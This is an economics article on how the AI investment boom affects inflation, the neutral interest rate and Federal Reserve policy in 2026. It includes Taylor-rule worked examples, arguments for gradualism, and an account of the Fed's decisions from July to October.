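Lane (2026), in *AI and monetary policy*, sets out both sides in more detail. Philip Lane is on the executive board of the European Central Bank (ECB), but the speech gives his own views. He starts with the case in which people foresee the gains from AI and spend more in advance, which raises inflation early, and cites a May speech by Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed. But Lane doubts that people know enough about AI's effects to do this. Many are uncertain about their own jobs, and spending habits change slowly. If households spend more only as the extra income arrives, much of the early inflation disappears.

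This helps Warsh's case, as do Lane's points that consumption would grow less if the gains went mainly to owners of capital and that precautionary saving could hold r\* down.

Other sources of early inflation don't depend on what households expect. Companies have to build a lot of computing capacity before they can use it, and data centres push up energy prices until energy supply catches up. Lane cites an ECB study of an extreme scenario in which gas-fired power stations supply all the electricity AI data centres use. In that scenario, gas prices rise by about 9% in Europe and Asia by 2026, and data centres account for around two percentage points of the increase. He also cites International Monetary Fund research in which AI raises US electricity prices by up to 8.6% by 2030.

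The effect on r\* could also differ between regions. In one of Lane's scenarios, AI production stays in the United States and Chinese firms adopt AI faster than European ones, so investors move capital out of Europe. Europeans could still become richer by licensing American AI, but investment in Europe would be weak and r\* there would fall. AI could then justify higher interest rates in the United States and lower ones in the euro area.

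Lane also discusses work by Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, in which optimism about AI can be partly self-fulfilling. Investors finance a surge of investment. Interest rates are high during the surge, then drop sharply once capital is abundant and most income goes to people who save a lot. If investors lose confidence before then, the boom collapses. So even if AI eventually brings low interest rates, cutting rates during the boom could be a mistake.

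Lane concludes that the net effect on r\* is uncertain and that central banks should follow the data. That is safer than betting on one outcome, but, as Warsh and Daly both point out, the data arrive late.

Several of Warsh's colleagues at the Fed put more weight on demand. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, saw AI-driven demand as his main inflation concern, according to the research firm MacroMicro, and said the Fed would have to respond if demand kept rising relative to supply. Alberto Musalem of the St. Louis Fed pointed to consumer spending by people whose AI shares had risen. Axios reports that Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, also described AI investment as a source of strong demand. Warsh called these differences "one of the good family fights" when a senator raised them in July.

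### How 2026 compares with the 1990s

Warsh's argument relies heavily on Greenspan's example, so the table compares the two periods, using figures available at the time. Inflation is measured by the consumer price index for the 1990s and by the PCE index for the recent period. The consumer price index usually shows slightly higher inflation, so the actual gap in inflation between the periods is probably larger than it looks.

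| | Second half of the 1990s | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Core inflation | 2.7% in 1996 and falling | 3.4% in May |
| Policy rate minus core inflation | About 2.5 points in late 1996 | About 0.2 points |
| Import prices | Falling by 1997–98 | Up 4.2% in a year, excluding fuel |
| Computer hardware | Rapidly getting cheaper | Memory much dearer |
| Tariffs | Low and falling | Average of 12.1% in 2025 on goods unrelated to AI |
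| Energy | Cheap oil in 1998 | Oil shock from March, easing by late June |
| Dollar | Strong | Down about 9% against major currencies in 2025 |
| Federal budget | Deficit of 1.4% of GDP in 1996, surplus from 1998 | Deficit of nearly 6% of GDP in 2025 |
| Measured productivity growth | 0.3% in the year to late 1996 | About 2.2% in 2025 |

The second row is the biggest problem for the comparison. Greenspan wanted to leave rates unchanged when they were already well above inflation. According to Market Realist, Michael Pearce of the consultancy Oxford Economics wrote that recognising the productivity boom helped the Fed hold off on raising rates but was not an argument for cutting them to a level that would stimulate the economy. If Greenspan had been wrong, the Fed would have begun correcting the mistake with a fairly high rate and inflation below 3%, whereas a Fed that wrongly cut in mid-2026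 would begin with a real rate near zero and inflation well above target.

Most of the other differences also favour higher rates in 2026. Cheap imports and a strong dollar held down inflation while Greenspan waited, but tariffs, more expensive chips and a weaker dollar later pushed it up. Fed chair Jerome Powell estimated in March 2026 that tariffs accounted for 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points of core inflation, according to a senator's written question to Warsh (2026). If that was still true in May, and AI was directly adding another 0.2 to 0.3 points, core inflation without either would have been roughly 2.4% to 2.7%, much closer to the target but still above it.

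Warsh told the April hearing that he did not think tariffs explained the excess, although he could have used this calculation to argue that much of it was temporary. In his written answers, he said that inflation "is up to the Fed". If so, inflation of 3.4% suggests that monetary policy has been too loose, which makes it hard to argue for loosening it further.

If excessive government spending causes inflation, as Warsh believes, he has more reason to worry about the budget deficit than Greenspan did. In the 1990s, the government was borrowing less each year, which left more savings to finance computers and telecommunications. In 2026, the government and the AI companies are both borrowing heavily.

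Measured productivity growth looks better in 2026 than in 1996, but the comparison is misleading. The low official figure for 1996 was probably wrong, as Greenspan suspected. Growth in 2026 was respectable, but Warsh himself said the improvement came before the gains from AI.

The comparison holds in some important ways. In both periods, national statistics measured a new technology poorly, and estimates of potential output based on past trends could be badly out of date. Pay growth had slowed by June 2026, perhaps partly because workers feared losing their jobs, as some Fed officials believed they did in 1996. These are good reasons for the Fed not to assume that strong growth must cause inflation.

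In other respects, though, 2026 looks more like 1999 than 1996. In 1999, investors already expected enormous gains from the technology, rising share prices were supporting consumption, and unemployment was about as low as in 2026. By early 2000, Greenspan himself wanted higher rates, although he still believed in the productivity boom. Core inflation was then more than a percentage point lower than in 2026.

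### The Fed in June 2026

In *Warsh's Challenges* (2026), the economist John Cochrane asked whether Warsh, the new chair, should lower rates because AI is coming or fight the inflation from oil and tariffs. When Warsh chaired his first meeting on 16–17 June, most of the pressure was to fight inflation.

Inflation was well above target and at its highest since 2023, Curran and Saraiva report. The committee voted unanimously to keep the policy rate at 3.5% to 3.75%, but nine of the 18 officials who submitted forecasts expected at least one increase by the end of the year. Warsh did not submit a forecast. Some of the nine expected two or three increases, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website. Three months earlier, nearly the same group had been signalling cuts. Since then, an energy shock had hit the economy and employers had added more jobs than forecasters expected.

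Officials discussed AI mainly as a source of higher prices. "Many" of the 19 thought demand for AI infrastructure would keep pushing up the prices of technology products and electricity, according to the minutes quoted in the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Fed chair Warsh sidesteps Senate questions on inflation, AI, contact with Trump*.

The Taylor rule gives a rough estimate of how much hidden supply AI would have had to create to justify lower rates at that point. With core inflation of 3.4%, an r\* of 1% and an output gap of zero, the rule prescribes a policy rate of 5.1%. For it to prescribe the actual rate of about 3.6%, output would have to be 3% below potential. For it to prescribe 1%, the level that Van Hollen said Trump wanted by the end of the year, output would have to be about 8% below potential. The version of the rule that puts twice the weight on the output gap halves both shortfalls.

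At the Bulletin's median estimate of half a percentage point a year, AI would take about six years to raise potential output by 3%. A gap that size would also normally mean high unemployment, but Warsh had told senators in April that the economy was close to full employment.

The pressure for an increase eased somewhat over the next few weeks. According to The Corner's *ECB and Fed adopt ‘dovish’ stance in Sintra*, the United States and Iran agreed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route for much of the world's oil, and the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, said at Sintra that the risks were more balanced than when the ECB had raised its rate two weeks earlier. The Journal reported that US consumer prices fell between May and June for the first time in six years, which brought annual consumer price inflation down from 4.2% to 3.5%. At the time of Sintra, investors still expected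 the Fed to raise its policy rate at least once by the end of the year.

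## 28 July 2026: how a misread boom leads to a wrong interest rate

On the day the Bulletin came out, investors saw about a one-in-three chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its policy rate at the meeting then under way, according to the Fed's minutes. Economists who agreed on every published figure could still have disagreed about whether it should raise the rate, because the answer depended on potential output and r\*, which they could not observe.

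### Two ways to get the rate wrong

Aldasoro and colleagues argue that AI makes such disagreements harder to settle. Strong growth may come from investment and rising share prices, which could fade, or from a lasting increase in what the economy can produce. AI may also be changing r\* and the natural rate of unemployment, the benchmarks central banks normally use to tell the difference.

A central bank that overestimates the gains in supply or underestimates the rise in demand will set its policy rate too low. If it makes the opposite error, it will set the rate too high. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

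| Misreading | How it could happen | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Too much supply | The bank mistakes busier staff for better technology | Too low |
| Too little demand | The bank keeps an old estimate of r\* while data-centre investment pushes r\* up | Too low |
| Too little supply | The bank projects potential output from the years before AI | Too high |
| Too much demand | The bank expects shareholders to spend gains that they actually save | Too high |

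Aldasoro and colleagues add that the effects differ between sectors, which can cause problems even if the bank gets the national totals right. Suppose the firms that build and equip data centres make up 10% of an economy and are running 5% above capacity, while all other firms are about 0.6% below. The national output gap is zero, but scarce electricians can win large pay rises, while few employers cut pay when business is slow. If each point of excess demand adds 0.4 points to a sector's inflation and each point of slack subtracts only 0.1, national inflation is about 0.15 points higher than it would be if every sector were running at capacity.

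### A worked example

The Taylor rule gives a rough idea of how much these misreadings matter. Fed staff estimated core PCE inflation at 3.3% in June 2026. With r\* at 1% and no output gap, the rule prescribes

$$1 + 3.3 + 0.5\,(3.3 - 2) + 0.5 \times 0 = 4.95\%$$

If the central bank wrongly believes that AI has raised potential output by 1%, it thinks the economy is producing 1% less than it could, and the prescribed rate falls to 4.45%, half a point too low. If the true r\* has also risen to 1.5% while the bank still assumes it is 1%, the correct rate is 5.45%, and the bank's rate is a full point too low.

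In a real productivity boom, potential output and r\* could both rise. If potential output rises by 1% and r\* by half a point, the two effects cancel and the rule still prescribes 4.95%. The table compares these cases, with actual output and inflation the same in each.

| What AI has really done | What the bank believes | Correct rate | Bank's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Potential output is up 1% | 4.95% | 4.45% |
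| Raised r\* by 0.5 points | Potential output is up 1% | 5.45% | 4.45% |
| Raised potential output by 1% | Nothing has changed | 4.45% | 4.95% |
| Raised potential output by 1% and r\* by 0.5 points | Nothing has changed | 4.95% | 4.95% |
| Raised potential output by 1% and r\* by 0.5 points | Potential output is up 1% | 4.95% | 4.45% |

In the last two rows, a bank that ignores AI sets the right rate, while one that correctly spots the extra supply from higher productivity but misses the change in r\* sets it too low.

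The effects cancel only because of the numbers in this example. The balanced-approach rule puts twice as much weight on the output gap as the Taylor rule does, so it would prescribe 4.45% in the same boom. The effects may also come at different times, because r\* can rise as soon as companies start investing, while potential output takes two years to rise by 1% at the Bulletin's median estimate of half a percentage point a year. The Taylor rule would then prescribe 5.45% at first and 4.95% two years later. If spending grew as fast as potential output, no gap would open and the rate would stay at 5.45%.

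An error about the natural rate of unemployment works in much the same way. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* (2026), part of its July report to Congress, sets out a version of the Taylor rule that replaces the output-gap term with the natural rate of unemployment minus the actual rate. Suppose unemployment rises from 4.2% to 4.7% because employers want skills that job seekers don't have. The natural rate has risen too, so the rule prescribes no change. A central bank that still puts the natural rate at 4.2% will cut its policy rate by half a point, which pushes up inflation but doesn't give job seekers the missing skills. But if unemployment rose because worried households were saving more, the natural rate would still be 4.2% and the cut would be right.

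This illustration does not show that the Fed's actual rate of 3.5% to 3.75% was wrong. It assumes an r\* of 1% and ignores how the economy would have developed if the Fed had followed the rule earlier. The Fed's own calculations for the first quarter, based on several rules, gave rates only a little above its target range.

The choice of rule can also matter more than the misreading of AI. On 28 July, leading rules prescribed rates from 3.76% to 6.01%, according to the newsletter fedagenda's *Monetary Rules Report* (2026). The highest rate came from the original Taylor rule. With Taylor's own r\* of 2%, the example above gives nearly the same rate, 5.95%. The range across rules is more than four times the half-point error from overestimating AI's effect on supply.

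### The case for moving gradually

Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that a gradual approach guided by the data may reduce the risk of errors, but they don't explain why. The Yale economist Brainard made the classic argument for gradualism in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), which considers a policymaker who does not know how strongly a policy will work.

Suppose inflation is $x$ points above target, and raising the policy rate by $u$ points lowers inflation by $bu$. The central bank knows only that $b$ has an average of $\bar b$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If it wants to make the expected squared miss as small as possible, it minimises

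$$E[(x - bu)^2] = (\bar b u - x)^2 + \sigma^2 u^2$$

The first term is the miss that the bank expects. The second is the risk from not knowing the strength of its own policy, and it grows with the size of the move. The best choice is

$$u = \frac{x}{\bar b} \times \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma/\bar b)^2}$$

For example, suppose inflation is 1.3 points above target, and each point added to the policy rate lowers inflation by half a point on average, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a point. A bank that knew $b$ for certain would raise its rate by 2.6 points. The uncertain bank raises it by about 2.1 points and accepts that inflation will probably stay slightly above target. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, said the approach was to work out the right policy while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less", according to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999),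 from the Reserve Bank of Australia.

Brainard's argument for doing less covers a single decision, so it doesn't by itself show that a bank should move gradually. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the argument to a series of decisions and finds that adjusting in steps is best.

A more serious problem is that Brainard's argument doesn't cover most of the uncertainty in the Bulletin. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), also from the Reserve Bank of Australia, explains that in standard models, uncertainty about future shocks gives no reason for caution. Adding an unknown shock to $x$ makes every policy riskier by the same amount, so the best $u$ stays the same. Uncertainty about potential output is mostly of this kind, because it concerns how much restraint the economy needs rather than what a given rise in the policy rate will do.

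AI could also make the effect of a rate change less certain. The big technology companies are tied to long-term contracts for data centres, so a small rise in the policy rate might barely affect their investment. Or it might set off a fall in AI shares and a sharp drop in spending. This is a better argument for changing rates in small steps than the general uncertainty about productivity.

Poor estimates of potential output do justify responding more cautiously to the output gap. Suppose half of the variation in a bank's estimates of the gap is noise. If the latest estimate is −1%, the bank's best guess should be closer to −0.5%, and the Taylor rule would then imply a cut of a quarter of a point instead of half a point. But core inflation is easier to measure, so the bank has less reason to play down a high reading, and it can respond firmly to inflation even if it is sceptical about AI's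 effects on supply.

Ben Bernanke, then a Fed governor, gave two more reasons for gradualism in a May 2004 speech. He said gradualism can improve a central bank's control over long-term interest rates and reduce financial stress, but he reached no firm conclusion about how much each reason mattered (USINFO, 2004).

Long-term rates depend partly on what people expect the policy rate to be. Suppose a bank raises its policy rate by a quarter of a point and everyone expects three more such rises over the next nine months. The average policy rate expected over the next two years immediately rises by about 0.8 points, and two-year borrowing costs should rise roughly in line. Small steps can have a large effect, but only if people expect the bank to follow through. A bank that promises to follow the data can't guarantee further rises, so the Bulletin's advice to move in small steps partly conflicts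 with its advice to follow the data.

### The cost of acting late

The Fed's "inertial" rule shows what gradualism does to the numbers. Each quarter, the bank moves its policy rate 15% of the way towards the rate that another formula prescribes. Applying this to the Taylor rule in the example, the outcome after a year depends on where the bank started:

- A bank starts at the correct rate of 4.95% but wrongly concludes that AI justifies 4.45%. After a year its rate is 4.71%, so moving gradually has cut the error from half a point to about a quarter.
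- A bank starts at about 3.6%, the middle of the Fed's range in July 2026, and correctly concludes that it should be at 4.95%. After a year its rate is only 4.26%, still 0.7 points too low.
- A bank starts at about 3.6% and wrongly aims for 4.45%. After a year its rate is 4.02%, or 0.9 points too low.

Gradualism is therefore useful to a central bank whose rate is already about right, but much less useful to one that has fallen behind. Greenspan's Fed was closer to the first case in 1996, when the real policy rate was well above zero. In 2026 the real policy rate was close to zero.

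The economist Ulf Söderström showed in 2002 that Brainard's conclusion can also be reversed if the bank doesn't know how long inflation will last. Suppose inflation is one point above target, and a year from now either all of that excess or only half of it will remain, with equal probability. The average squared miss is 0.625. If the bank knew that three-quarters would remain, it would be 0.5625, so uncertainty adds 0.0625. If the bank had first reduced the excess to half a point, uncertainty would add only a quarter as much. A bank therefore gains more from reducing inflation early when it knows less about how persistent inflation will be.

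This matters in 2026 because the price increases from tariffs, oil and memory chips may each look temporary but still affect what people expect. The BIS simulated an oil shock in an economic model and compared a central bank that left its rate unchanged with one that followed a Taylor rule. Leaving the rate unchanged preserved some output but led to more inflation. This trade-off worsened when the shock was more severe and when firms based their prices partly on past inflation. The BIS argues in its annual report that accepting a one-off price rise still makes sense, but only up to a point.

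Several Fed policymakers wanted a quarter-point increase in July, and a few of them thought it would help avoid a steeper and more damaging series of increases later. Most preferred to hold the rate steady, and policymakers generally expected the data due before their September meeting to make the inflation outlook clearer. Either side could have cited the Bulletin's support for gradual, data-guided policy, since a quarter-point increase is a gradual step and waiting would give policymakers more data.

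Donald Kohn, by then a Fed governor, had drawn this distinction in March 2004. In remarks collected by Wrightson, he said that patience could mean waiting before doing anything, or starting sooner but raising rates more slowly. Starting sooner might give the Fed a better idea of how the economy responds, while a central bank that waits learns only from what happens without a rate rise. The drawback is that the first rise may prove unnecessary, though a quarter-point rise is easy to reverse.

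### Rules that do not use r\*

Another response to uncertainty about r\* and potential output is to use a rule that needs neither. In 2002 Athanasios Orphanides and John Williams, who now heads the New York Fed, studied policy rules for a central bank that does not know the natural rates of interest and unemployment. They found that it was more costly to underestimate the errors in these natural rates than to overestimate them, and they recommended "difference" rules, which tell the bank how much to change its rate from the current level. The version in the Fed's 2026 report is

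$$R_t = R_{t-1} + 0.5\,(\pi_t - 2) - (u_t - u_{t-4})$$

where

- $R_t$ is the policy rate this quarter and $R_{t-1}$ the rate last quarter;
- $\pi_t$ is core inflation over the past year;
- $u_t$ is the unemployment rate and $u_{t-4}$ the rate a year earlier.

Starting from about 3.6%, with core inflation at 3.3% and unemployment unchanged, it prescribes about 4.3%.

This version suits an AI boom better than the Fed's older one, which responds to any output growth. If technology lets the same staff produce more, unemployment need not change, and the rule does not prescribe a higher rate. But if firms hire people to meet a surge in spending, unemployment falls and the prescribed rate rises.

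It works less well if AI puts people out of work. Suppose unemployment jumps by half a percentage point and stays there because displaced workers lack the skills for new jobs. The comparison with a year earlier then lowers the prescribed rate by half a point in each of four quarters, or two points in all, although a lower rate can't fix a shortage of skills.

Inflation has a similar cumulative effect. If it stayed at 3.3%, the rule would add 0.65 points to the interest rate every quarter, taking it to about 6.2% within a year. This helps explain why the Fed warns that such rules often make inflation and employment more volatile. The bank may keep raising its rate before earlier increases have had their full effect, then have to cut sharply.

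Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland propose a useful standard for comparing the rules in the Fed's reports: a good simple rule should do reasonably well in every model of the economy, even if it is not the best in any of them. For AI, those models would have to include a productivity boom and an investment boom that ends badly. The BIS likewise says that policy should be robust across a wide range of scenarios, but it does not name a rule that meets this test.

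The central bank could also look at nominal GDP. One such rule compares nominal GDP growth with a 4% target, roughly 2% real growth plus 2% inflation, according to fedagenda. If AI raised real growth to 3% while nominal GDP still grew by 4%, inflation would be about 1%, and under the rule the bank would leave its interest rate unchanged. The bank would not have to estimate how much of the growth came from AI, but it would have to tolerate inflation below its usual target.

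This approach has a weakness, because nominal GDP includes export prices. In Korea, where higher chip prices helped push nominal growth above 26%, a rule with a 4% target would have required a far too high interest rate. The United States is less exposed because chip exports are a much smaller part of its economy.

### Telling a demand boom from a supply boom

The BIS identifies harmful supply shocks by looking for economies where growth is lower and inflation is higher than forecasters expected. The same method can help identify the cause of a boom, since higher inflation than expected points to demand and lower inflation than expected points to supply.

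Jobs, pay and how widely prices are rising can then help confirm or correct that first reading. The combinations below are rules of thumb drawn from the mechanisms discussed so far, and each assumes that the pattern lasts for several quarters.

| What the data show | Likely explanation | What it implies for the policy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and inflation beat forecasts, most prices rise faster, unemployment falls, and pay speeds up more than productivity | Demand boom | Higher |
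| Growth beats forecasts, inflation falls short, unemployment is steady, and productivity improves most at firms that use AI | Supply boom | Lower, unless r\* has risen |
| Growth is strong and inflation steady, while spending on AI equipment and the output of firms that use it both rise | Demand and supply are rising together | Little change for now |
| Prices jump for chips, software and electricity but not for much else | Shortages in the AI industry | Little change, if the price rises stop |
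| Unemployment and vacancies both rise, and pay growth does not slow | Higher natural rate of unemployment | No cut |
| Unemployment rises while vacancies, pay growth and inflation fall | Weak demand, perhaps because people fear for their jobs | Lower |

Several popular indicators do little to distinguish the two kinds of boom. Investment and share prices rise in both, because companies and investors respond to the gains they expect. Measured productivity can also rise in both, but it becomes more informative if it holds up after sales slow, as it did in the 2001 recession.

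The American data in July 2026 did not fit any row neatly. Some Fed policymakers thought underlying inflation was high even excluding the items that tariffs and energy affect most, which suggests a demand boom. Job openings had also risen modestly. But unemployment was steady and pay growth had slowed, which fits a demand boom less well.

Consumer spending grew only very modestly in the first quarter, according to the Federal Reserve, even though share prices were high, but it strengthened in the second. A policymaker who assessed the wealth effect in May could have reached a different conclusion by July.

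Firms' profit margins were another mixed signal. A couple of policymakers had heard from businesses that were absorbing higher costs in their margins, and a couple of others had heard from firms that expected customers to resist further price rises. Both reports would be surprising if demand were strong everywhere.

The July figures look most consistent with shortages in the AI industry on top of the effects of tariffs and oil, with some signs of a wider demand boom. Policymakers had seemed more worried about demand at their June meeting. Most said that above-potential growth, driven partly by AI investment, could make inflation more persistent, according to the minutes reprinted in TrendMacro's *FOMC Minutes* (2026).

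### How much risk does AI add?

Aldasoro and colleagues say that greater uncertainty raises the risk of a wrong interest rate, which is hard to dispute, but they don't say by how much. The increase could be small, because central banks were already making large errors before AI. Independent errors do not simply add up, since they sometimes offset each other. If the typical error without AI is $a$ and AI adds an independent error with a typical size of $c$, the typical total is

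$$\sqrt{a^2 + c^2}$$

Suppose the policy rate is typically one point away from its ideal level even without AI. If AI adds a typical error of half a point, as in the simplest case above, the total rises 12%, to 1.12 points. If AI adds a full point, the total rises 41%, to 1.41 points. These inputs are guesses, but central banks could have used a calculation like this to judge whether the added error was minor or serious.

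The duration of the error matters as much as its size. In the Brainard example, each percentage point on the policy rate changes inflation by half a point, so setting the rate half a point wrong would move inflation by about a quarter of a point. A central bank could tolerate that for a year. The mistakes of the 1970s did so much damage partly because the Fed misjudged potential output for years.

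The Bulletin also doesn't say whether central banks are more likely to set rates too low or too high. It is written for central banks everywhere, so a single answer would probably be wrong for many of them. A country that imports AI equipment, has weak consumer spending and has inflation near its target could easily keep its rate too high. In the United States in July 2026, a rate that was too low seemed the more likely error, because inflation was well above target and the rate was below what most of the usual rules prescribed. That could change quickly if AI investment collapsed.

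The less likely error could still do more damage. A rate that is too low lets inflation persist and encourages companies to borrow even more for data centres, while one that is too high destroys jobs and could end the AI boom. If the boom ended anyway, the Fed would want room to cut. It cut its rate by 4.75 percentage points in 2001, but from about 3.6%, a cut that large would take the rate below zero. Raising the rate first would give the Fed more room but could trigger the bust.

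## July to December 2026: what central banks did next

In the second half of 2026 the Fed decided three times whether to raise its policy rate early or wait for more data. It waited in July, raised the rate in September and waited again in October. Every dissenter voted for a higher rate.

| Meeting | Policy rate afterwards | Vote | Who dissented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28–29 July | 3.5–3.75% | 9–3 | Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, for a quarter-point rise |
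| 15–16 September | 3.75–4% | 12–0 | Nobody |
| 27–28 October | 3.75–4% | 10–2 | Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, for a quarter-point rise |

In early December, investors expected another quarter-point rise at the 8–9 December meeting. Warsh had once thought AI would make lower rates possible, but they were no longer under discussion.

### The July disagreement about AI

In its 29 July statement, the Federal Reserve (2026) called productivity growth and capital investment strong, and attributed inflation partly to supply shocks in certain sectors, including energy. The statement did not mention AI.

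The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, July 28–29, 2026* (2026) show that policymakers discussed AI at length. Several thought the AI build-out had so far raised consumer prices only in certain categories. Several others thought it was already raising prices more widely by adding to total demand, or would do so fairly soon. A few said it was too early to tell. The minutes give no names or exact numbers, but neither of the two larger groups seems to have had a majority.

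This disagreement matters for interest rates. If AI only makes laptops and software more expensive, its effect on inflation is temporary, and a rate rise in July 2026 might have most of its impact after that effect had faded. If AI is adding to spending across the economy, the upward pressure on inflation lasts as long as the spending keeps growing, and the usual remedy is a higher policy rate.

The two cases are hard to tell apart at first. Some policymakers pointed out that steel had become much more expensive along with chips. Data centres, car makers and ordinary builders all need steel, so a shortage that begins with AI can raise prices in unrelated industries. That would look like a general rise in demand even if household spending had not risen.

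Some policymakers expected AI to lower inflation eventually by reducing firms' costs and expanding supply, but they also disagreed about how long this would take. The Fed's staff expected output to grow slightly faster than potential in 2027, partly because of AI investment, and inflation to return to about 2% only in 2028. In their forecast, any extra supply from AI would therefore not keep up with demand in 2027.

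Those who favoured a rise said that price pressures were broad and that policy needed to be tighter. That could be true whether the cause was AI, tariffs or oil, so the three dissents were not judgements about AI.

### Warsh at Jackson Hole

On 28 August Warsh spoke at the Kansas City Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. A year earlier he had been confident that AI would bring disinflation, but in *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026) he mostly asked questions about AI's effects. He asked whether AI would cause a large and lasting rise in productivity, and if so, when. He also asked whether it would replace workers or make them more useful, and whether the next models would need even more capital or help to design cheaper ones.

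He also asked what will happen to the price of tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. The two leading AI developers are reportedly selling over $100 billion a year, more than six times as much as a year earlier. The price of tokens matters for inflation because it helps determine who gets the savings from AI. Suppose AI saves a law firm $100 of work on each contract. If the tokens cost $90, the firm can cut its fee by at most $10 without losing money. If competition between AI developers brings the cost down to $5, the firm can cut its fee by up to $95, even though the technology is no more productive.

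Warsh's view of how hard it is to read the economy was close to the Bulletin's. He said that the Fed directly observes only activity and has to infer what is happening to supply, so its judgement of the balance between supply and demand is imprecise. He wished that policymakers could rely on something like the Taylor rule but did not think they knew enough to do so.

That uncertainty did not lead him to argue for lower rates. PCE inflation was 3.7% over twelve months and 4.1% at an annual rate over six months. He said that in the months ahead the Fed had to be confident that underlying inflation was moving to its target "clearly and at sufficient speed", and he was not persuaded that it was, despite the summer's better figures.

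Warsh looked at the 199 components of the PCE index to judge how widely prices were rising. Over the past year, 54% of goods and services had risen in price by more than 3%, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. If this is a simple count of components, about 44 more than usual were rising that fast. The electronics, software and electricity components are too few to account for the difference. But the measure cannot show whether prices rose because demand was strong or because firms had passed on energy and tariff costs.

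Warsh attributed more than half of the year's growth in business investment to AI. He also preferred final purchases by households and firms to GDP as a guide to the economy. These purchases had grown at a rate of nearly 3% so far that year, but they include imported servers, which make the measure look stronger than domestic production. However, a central bank that had trusted the first GDP figure would have underestimated the strength of the economy. Warsh (2026) noted in October, in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, that statisticians had raised their estimate of GDP growth in the first half of 2026 from 1.8% to 2.4%.

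### The September rise

On 16 September the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee voted unanimously to raise interest rates by a quarter point. The increase was the first since July 2023 and came after months in which President Trump had pressed for a cut, according to Rogers (2026), in *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*.

Energy probably did more than AI to determine when central banks acted. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026) report a staff estimate that total PCE inflation edged up to 3.8% in August, led by energy, while core inflation stayed at 3.4%. Staff attributed most of the increase in both measures from a year earlier to past tariffs, higher energy and input costs, and higher consumer technology prices linked to the AI build-out, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

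AI may also have affected interest rates through the bond market. Yields on two- to ten-year US government bonds had risen by about 0.35 percentage points since the July meeting. Most of the reasons, such as the expected rate rise, strong economic data and events abroad, had little to do with AI. But market commentators also mentioned competition for capital from companies borrowing to build AI infrastructure. If AI borrowing makes other loans more expensive, it restrains house-building and small firms to some extent without the Fed acting. Economists would expect this if the boom had raised r\*, although higher yields alone do not prove that it had.

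There was no sign of overheating in pay. Average hourly earnings had risen by 3.1% in the year to August, a smaller rise than in the year before, although unemployment had fallen to 4.1%. Warsh had said at Jackson Hole that pay had not been a reliable guide to future inflation for a very long time, so the pay figures were unlikely to change his mind.

### How a new method lowered measured inflation

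The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the PCE index, was due to change its methods at the end of September. Fed staff estimated that this would lower core inflation in August from 3.4% to 3.2%. Free Press Journal's *US Fed Rate Hike* reported a staff estimate of 3.1% for September, presumably on the new method. Most of the apparent improvement from the 3.4% published for August therefore came from the change in measurement.

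Under the Taylor rule, with an r\* of 1% and no output gap, June's core inflation of 3.3% implied a policy rate of 4.95%, about 1.3 points above the middle of the Fed's range. Core inflation of 3.1% implies a rate of 4.65%, about 0.8 points above the middle of the new range. The gap narrowed by 0.55 points, of which 0.25 came from the September rate rise and 0.3 from lower measured inflation, nearly all of it due to the new method.

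If the new method is more accurate, the Fed was not as far behind as it seemed in July. Better price statistics also lowered measured inflation during the 1990s boom.

### A close call in October

*Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote* (Almazora, 2026) reports that by October Fed officials were increasingly treating the AI investment boom as a lasting source of inflation. The committee still left its rate unchanged. It explained in its statement that more information would help it decide what was needed to bring inflation down (Morningstar, *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement*, 2026).

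The minutes, published on 18 November, are more specific. 中财网 reports that many of those who supported waiting wanted to see whether demand for AI investment would last, how financing conditions would change and what effect the September rise was having. They also wanted to see how geopolitical events developed. A few said the decision was close. Some preferred to raise the rate immediately, and a few of these warned that delay could let high inflation become entrenched or force a larger, more disruptive increase later.

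Investors already expected rate rises in December and in 2027, and Rogers reports that several policymakers thought this made it less risky to leave the rate unchanged. Expectations of a rise push up the cost of longer loans even before the central bank acts.

The agreement between investors and Fed officials in October was weak evidence that either had read the AI boom correctly, because investors may have been repeating what the Fed had told them. In September the Fed had published its officials' forecasts, which also pointed to higher rates. At Jackson Hole Warsh had described a "hall-of-mirrors problem", in which markets rely on the Fed's guidance while the Fed relies on market prices, and both miss new developments.

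The Fed's pace was close to the gradual approach that Aldasoro and colleagues recommend. With a starting rate of about 3.6% and a goal of 4.95%, the inertial rule prescribes roughly 3.8% after one quarter and 4% after two. The middle of the Fed's range was just under 3.9% in October and would be about 4.1% after a quarter-point rise in December. This comparison doesn't show whether a gradual pace was fast enough for a central bank that started out behind.

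### From a few goods to the wider economy

Policymakers' views of AI shifted between July and October. The table uses the minutes' own words for how many held each view. The October entries come from 中财网 and Lichtenberg (2026), *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*.

| Subject | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| AI and prices | "Several" saw effects in select categories only, while "several others" saw or expected broader ones | "Many" saw AI demand raising the prices of consumer technology, and "several" saw pressure spreading beyond industries directly affected by data-centre construction |
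| Financial risks from AI | "Some" discussed the financing of the build-out | "Almost all" discussed the risk that returns would disappoint investors |
| Further rate rises | "Many" thought them likely to be necessary if inflation did not fall | "Almost all" thought them likely to be appropriate |

The first row shows a change of emphasis but not a settled view. "Several" people saw wider effects in both months. The main difference is that the October accounts include no opposing group who thought the effects were limited to a few goods. Some policymakers also warned that the surge in investment could push total demand further above supply if capacity grew more slowly than expected.

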